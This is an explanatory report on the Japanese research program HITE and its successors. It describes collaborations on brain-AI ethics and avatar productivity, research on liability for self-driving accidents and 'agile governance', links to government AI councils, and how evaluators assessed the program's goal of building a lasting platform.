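- Yuka Kato, of Kyoto Prefectural University of Medicine, is studying how older people with depression or worries about cognitive decline decide whom and what to trust, now that some support comes by phone, online or through AI chat. The team will run surveys and psychological experiments, develop better ways to present information, and test them in medical and welfare services.
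- Yasutomo Kimura, of Otaru University of Commerce, is working on trust in local government. The team plans a fact-checking system for local politics and will use generative AI to convert municipal PDFs into a form that computers can read, so that residents can see the evidence behind a claim.
- Yosuke Sunahara, of Kobe University, is looking at how misinformation and emotional appeals can "hack" an election. The team will test ways of presenting information in survey experiments, then work with the newspaper *Kobe Shimbun*, schools and local governments to put the results to use.

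Junya Morita and colleagues (2026) at Shizuoka University describe an older project in the program that studies echo chambers in local online communities and how to steer them.

The trust program overlaps somewhat with HITE, for example with Nakagawa's project, but it approaches AI differently. All three 2025 projects are of the problem-solving type, with AI as a tool or part of the background, whereas HITE studied how AI itself might affect ideas such as responsibility and personhood.

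RISTEX makes a similar distinction in its October 2025 brochure, which puts HITE and RInCA under ELSI and the trust program under solving social problems. The brochure also lists "brain-AI fusion technology" among the subjects that RISTEX staff study with JST's research departments, so some work on the ethics of AI continues outside the grant programs.

Like RInCA, the trust program has no call for proposals in 2026. A project like Matsuura's or Asada's would not fit easily into either of the two programs RISTEX has opened this year.

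## What influence has HITE had on AI research and policy in Japan?

HITE's best-documented influence is on research. Its scholars worked for more than two years with a JST neuroscience project on the ethics of linking brains to AI, and its grants brought lawyers, philosophers and engineers together to study who should be liable for accidents. Its influence on policy is harder to establish. One HITE researcher says that papers from the program contributed to an economy ministry report on governing new technology. Other HITE researchers sat on government AI councils, but some had joined before HITE funded them.

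In late 2023 Kokuryo's team surveyed all 24 projects and received replies from 16. Eleven respondents said their research would not have happened without HITE, and 13 said the program had widened their contacts with other researchers. These results may overstate HITE's influence, because people tend to judge their funders kindly and a third of the projects did not reply. Still, they are consistent with the 2018 survey, in which researchers valued HITE's meetings most.

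### The brain-AI fusion project

The request for help came from inside JST. In 2018 its ERATO program, which funds large basic-research projects, began supporting the neuroscientist Yuji Ikegaya's work on combining brains with AI. Ikegaya's team planned to put sensor chips in rats' brains so the animals could perceive things they normally cannot. It also wanted to decode hidden information in the brain with AI, connect brains to the internet, and link several brains together.

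The reviewers who selected the project thought it needed thorough ELSI work, with support from JST. In July 2019 the department in charge of ERATO asked RISTEX how to go about this. HITE was the only RISTEX program dealing with ELSI at the time.

HITE's managers and advisers worried that people might conclude that ethics was HITE's job and not the neuroscientists', or see the collaboration as a way of shielding the neuroscientists from criticism. The two sides therefore agreed on guidelines before they started. Each would stay independent and pay half the costs, and the neuroscientists would learn to think about the ethics of their own work. The two sides would get to know each other's fields before deciding whether to go further.

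The pandemic delayed the first meeting until December 2020. After four meetings the two sides decided to continue, and by March 2023 they had held nine more, along with seven study sessions and two online workshops with members of the public. Ryuma Shineha and Shu Ishida of Osaka University also led a survey of 2,000 members of the public and 108 neuroscience researchers.

The public knew little about neuroscience but mostly supported it, according to JST (2022). They cared more than the researchers about the risk of accidents and what would happen after one, and perhaps about privacy and the use of brain data in criminal investigations. The researchers were more interested in whether the science was sound and in issues such as stigma and fair access to the technology. A list of issues drawn up by researchers alone would probably have given too little space to accidents.

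The partners published the survey, a booklet, videos, illustrated records of their meetings, and a joint statement that included the arguments against brain-AI technology. Osaka University added five "ELSI NOTES" on topics such as manipulation and "neurorights" (proposed rights to protect the brain and mind). Most of this material is on the Ikegaya project's website because the partners regarded it as that project's own ELSI work.

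Ikegaya's side said that the exchange had helped them see their research from a new angle and had earned it some public trust. The gain in trust is a little awkward, since it is close to what HITE's advisers had worried about. Kokuryo gives no example of an experiment that the neuroscientists dropped or redesigned, so although the exchange changed what they discussed, it may not have changed their laboratory work.

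Shineha later chaired a panel outside HITE on AI that infers what people perceive from their brain activity, according to a membership list from October 2022. Hiroshi Nakagawa, who led HITE's PATH-AI project, was a member, and three ministries and the Cabinet Office sent observers. The panel's draft guidelines for companies, in CiNet's *脳情報を活用し知覚情報を推定するAI技術等の社会受容性確保に向けた調査研究* (2023), cover consent, discrimination, exaggerated claims and effects on consumers' values. The overlap with HITE is large, but Shineha was already a specialist in the ethics of new technology, so the panel might have been much the same without HITE.

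### Moonshot and the meaning of productivity

HITE's other big collaboration was with Moonshot, a government program for very ambitious research. Moonshot's Goal 1 is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. The program funds work under this goal on "cybernetic avatars", which include robots and digital stand-ins that people control remotely.

It is not entirely clear whether Moonshot approached HITE. RISTEX's evaluation committee wrote that both ERATO and Moonshot had asked HITE for help. Kokuryo describes a request only from ERATO, and says the Moonshot work grew out of talks with Norihiro Hagita, the director of Goal 1, that also included HITE's deputy supervisor, Hideaki Shiroyama.

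HITE's team started by mapping the problems of an aging society with a shrinking workforce, but got stuck. Hagita said the exchange should be a chance to think about what wealth is. This led the team to consider productivity, which the government expected avatars to raise.

At the first seminar, in August 2021, the participants agreed that labor productivity, the usual measure, works against including more people in the workforce. It is output divided by labor input, so it falls when people who produce less than average start working, even if everyone is better off. At the second, in November, they tried to add well-being to the measure but could not agree on how to quantify it. HITE's team then visited three avatar projects to understand the technology better.

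In August 2023 the team proposed a simpler solution, which it called "inclusive productivity". It divides output by the whole population, and splits the result into two parts:

output ÷ population = (output ÷ workers) × (workers ÷ population)

Suppose 50 people in a town of 100 have jobs and each produces 10 units. If avatars allow another 10 people to work, each producing 5 units, output per worker falls from 10 to about 9.2, but output per resident rises from 5 to 5.5. Avatars can therefore raise output per resident either by making workers more productive or by letting more people work.

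Economists already use this measure, which they call output per head, so only its application to avatars was new. It leaves out well-being, which the team decided to assess separately, but it gave the engineers a way to present inclusion as an economic gain.

The four rounds took two years instead of the planned one, and the last workshop often became heated. Kokuryo lists no publication from the exchange and does not say whether Moonshot adopted the measure. The evaluators praised both collaborations and thought other JST programs could learn from them, but the ERATO work produced much more.

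### From criminal liability to "agile governance"

HITE's work on liability began with three separate projects chosen in 2017, led by Minoru Asada, Kazuya Matsuura and Takako Yoshida. Yoshida's project was on the psychology of feeling in control of a machine. After the three teams discussed accidents for one of HITE's booklets, Kokuryo's team thought they might have the basis for a policy proposal.

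In November 2018 HITE held a study meeting with a Nagoya University team on self-driving cars and criminal liability. About 80 people came, including lawyers and officials. One speaker explained the safety standards for partly automated cars, while HITE's researchers made proposals for the longer term. Kokuryo says the meeting helped them judge whether their ideas were realistic, but mentions no change in the law. The evaluators thought only HITE could have brought these projects together.

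Tatsuhiko Inatani, who had worked on Asada's project, then took up the subject with Phillip Morgan of Cardiff University. They planned to test people in driving simulators, but the pandemic forced them to use online surveys and experiments. Inatani's final report describes three main findings:

- British respondents attributed self-driving accidents to a few clear causes. Japanese respondents also pointed to less obvious ones, and assigned more blame in total. Inatani's team feared that Japanese courts and the public might use hindsight to blame someone too harshly, while the British might overlook risks that come from the system as a whole.
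- People are bad at spotting things that rarely happen. The more reliable a machine is, the more likely its human supervisor is to miss an error, so a law that relies on the supervisor may not work.
- In a bargaining game that the researchers had rigged, participants blamed a human partner for their losses more than a robot or a computer. They seem to have expected a person to give way, but not a machine.

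Inatani concluded that no one can settle the right relationship between people and machines in advance, and that the law should help people keep revising it. This is close to "agile governance", an approach in which governments, companies and others keep reviewing a technology's risks and benefits and adjusting the rules.

Inatani was a member of a study group at Japan's economy ministry, METI, that promoted agile governance in three reports, published in 2020, 2021 and 2022. According to Inatani, the HITE papers became part of the theoretical basis for the reports, and the third, *Agile Governance Update* (2022), cites the project's work on liability. Inatani adds that the Digital Agency has since made agile governance one of its principles, and that G7 ministers have recognized the need for it.

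This is the strongest case for HITE's influence on policy, but it depends on a study group member's account of how their own work was used. The first report came out in the year the British project began, so any earlier influence would have to come from Asada's project.

The official evaluation of Inatani's project in May 2024 overstated the project's role by crediting it with proposing the concept of agile governance. METI (2022) presents agile governance as a model from the study group's own reports. Inatani's claim to have supplied part of the theory is more believable. The evaluators were mostly HITE's own people, including Kokuryo and Shiroyama, rather than the outside committee that reviewed the program.

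The evaluators also found weaknesses. Inatani's team had wanted to use game theory to predict how different laws would affect behavior, but did not produce a precise model. Its principles for dividing liability and its proposals for legislation also needed more work. The evaluators warned that developers might become careless if the law let them fix problems later, which is a serious objection to agile governance in general.

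### The other British projects

Inatani's project came from HITE's joint call with Britain. The call grew out of a workshop in September 2018, where 17 researchers from the two countries looked for common interests. JST (2019) announced the call the following May. It was the first that JST and the two British research councils had issued together, according to SIN Japan, the British government's science and innovation network in Japan.

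Japanese reviewers interviewed 29 of the 31 applicants. A joint board with four assessors and a chair from each country then met in London and chose the six projects. Britain contributed £2.4 million and JST contributed 180 million yen, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Social Scientists secure two awards to explore effects of AI on society*.

Ekaterina Hertog of Oxford and Nobuko Nagase of Ochanomizu University studied how far AI and robots could take over unpaid housework and care. They also compared what determines how men and women divide housework in the UK and Japan. According to HITE's news page, the project published results in the journal *PLOS ONE* in February 2023. Kokuryo thought the results could become important evidence for policymakers.

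Nakagawa's PATH-AI project on privacy, agency and trust had several links to the policy debate. In June 2021, Inatani spoke about METI's reports at a PATH-AI workshop. In October 2023, Nakagawa and Arisa Ema, who had led a project from HITE's first call, published recommendations on how Japan should respond to the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Kokuryo lists the recommendations among the researchers' outside activities, so they may not have come from PATH-AI.

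The evaluators described the joint call as outstanding and wanted RISTEX to use the experience in other programs. Some of the cooperation continued at least until the grants ended. The Kyoto and Cardiff teams visited each other in 2022 and 2023, held a closing symposium that drew 80 people, and planned to write more papers together. Inatani also built contacts in Vienna, Zurich and the United States, and passed the network on to a law and policy research center at Kyoto University with its own budget. Hiroki Habuka, a METI official who worked with the study group, later became a professor there and advised Inatani's project.

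### Government councils and careers

HITE was directly connected to the communications ministry's council on AI and society. Shiroyama was a member and chaired its subcommittee on the effects of AI, and a RISTEX manager attended as an observer. Kokuryo says the council and HITE kept each other informed about their work, but does not name a guideline or project that changed as a result.

Several HITE researchers also worked for the council. Ema, the legal scholar Fumio Shimpo and the economist Isamu Yamamoto all joined in October 2016. Ema's and Shimpo's HITE projects began a month later, and Yamamoto received a first HITE grant a year later. HITE could have been the reason for these appointments only if the ministry was influenced by grants that had not yet started. It is just as likely that the researchers brought the council's concerns to HITE.

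Ema has had the most prominent career in AI governance of anyone HITE funded. HITE gave Ema 34.6 million yen for a project on helping people notice values other than their own. The project ended in March 2020. Ema joined the ministry's study group on AI governance in 2018 and the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Council in May 2023, and chaired a group on AI governance at the Japan Deep Learning Association. HITE may have helped Ema get these roles, but Kokuryo lists them without saying so.

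Nakagawa's career shows a similar pattern. Nakagawa joined the ministry's AI governance group in 2018, more than a year before PATH-AI began. Nakagawa became deputy chair of a Japan Fair Trade Commission study group on digital markets in 2020 and one of the commission's digital advisers in 2021. Both of these appointments came after the HITE grant, but the timing alone doesn't show that the grant led to them.

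The evidence is better that HITE influenced how researchers worked with each other, and the program clearly helped to shape a small field. In 2020 the Robotics Society of Japan had a committee on robot law and ethics, with Inatani as chair and Nakagawa as vice-chair. Six of its 12 members had led HITE projects. The committee's annual report, *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* (稲谷 and 浅田 [Inatani and Asada], 2021), names three HITE projects as related research, and many of the committee's meetings were also meetings of those projects.

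HITE also had some influence on companies and charities. Yuichi Washida of Hitotsubashi University, who received 17.4 million yen to develop ways of imagining unexpected futures, has run workshops for companies such as Panasonic and Hitachi. Kokuryo also says that Hideyuki Ando's project on technology and well-being led to the creation in 2018 of a foundation that supports research on well-being.

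HITE's connection to Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is harder to establish. HITE had closed more than a year earlier, and both Kokuryo's report and the committee's review predate the act, so neither can be evidence of an effect on it. HITE's ideas could have reached the people preparing the law through Ema's seat on the AI Strategy Council or METI's work on agile governance. But these are only possibilities, and a council member draws on far more than the results of one old grant.

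### Did HITE build its platform?

HITE's main goal was to build the co-evolution platform. Some projects tried to create software for it but gave up. In the end, Kokuryo's team concluded that HITE itself was the platform. It had six functions: anticipating problems, creating a shared vocabulary, holding discussions, communicating with the public, working out solutions with outside partners, and building networks.

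On this basis, Kokuryo judged that HITE had largely met its goal. The ERATO and Moonshot collaborations were the main examples of the platform in use.

The evaluation committee was less convinced. It found the list of functions valuable, but thought that HITE had only tested prototypes of the parts and had not established a platform. It saw no prospect yet of sustaining one. It also complained that the goal had never been specific enough to discuss whether HITE had reached it, or why not. The committee could not tell from Kokuryo's report how HITE had judged the results of its individual projects.

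The committee was right about the goal. If HITE was the platform, it achieved its goal simply by running, and the platform closed with it in March 2024. That does not fit well with the original plan for something permanent. Kokuryo acknowledged that outside partners had paid part of the cost of joint work, but never enough for the platform to support itself. The committee did not put all the blame on HITE, and called the lack of a lasting platform a fundamental problem for Japanese science policy.

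Parts of HITE's work have continued elsewhere, including in Inatani's RInCA project on robots. RInCA's project on brain technology, described in JST's *ELSCI and Governance as the Measures for the Era of Neurotechnology Native*, deals with questions of identity and rights like those in the ERATO exchange. By late 2023 several universities had set up ELSI centers and JST's large technology programs had begun to include ELSI teams, though Kokuryo does not credit HITE with either. HITE's website was still online in July 2026, but the latest entry on its news page was dated 1 January 2024.
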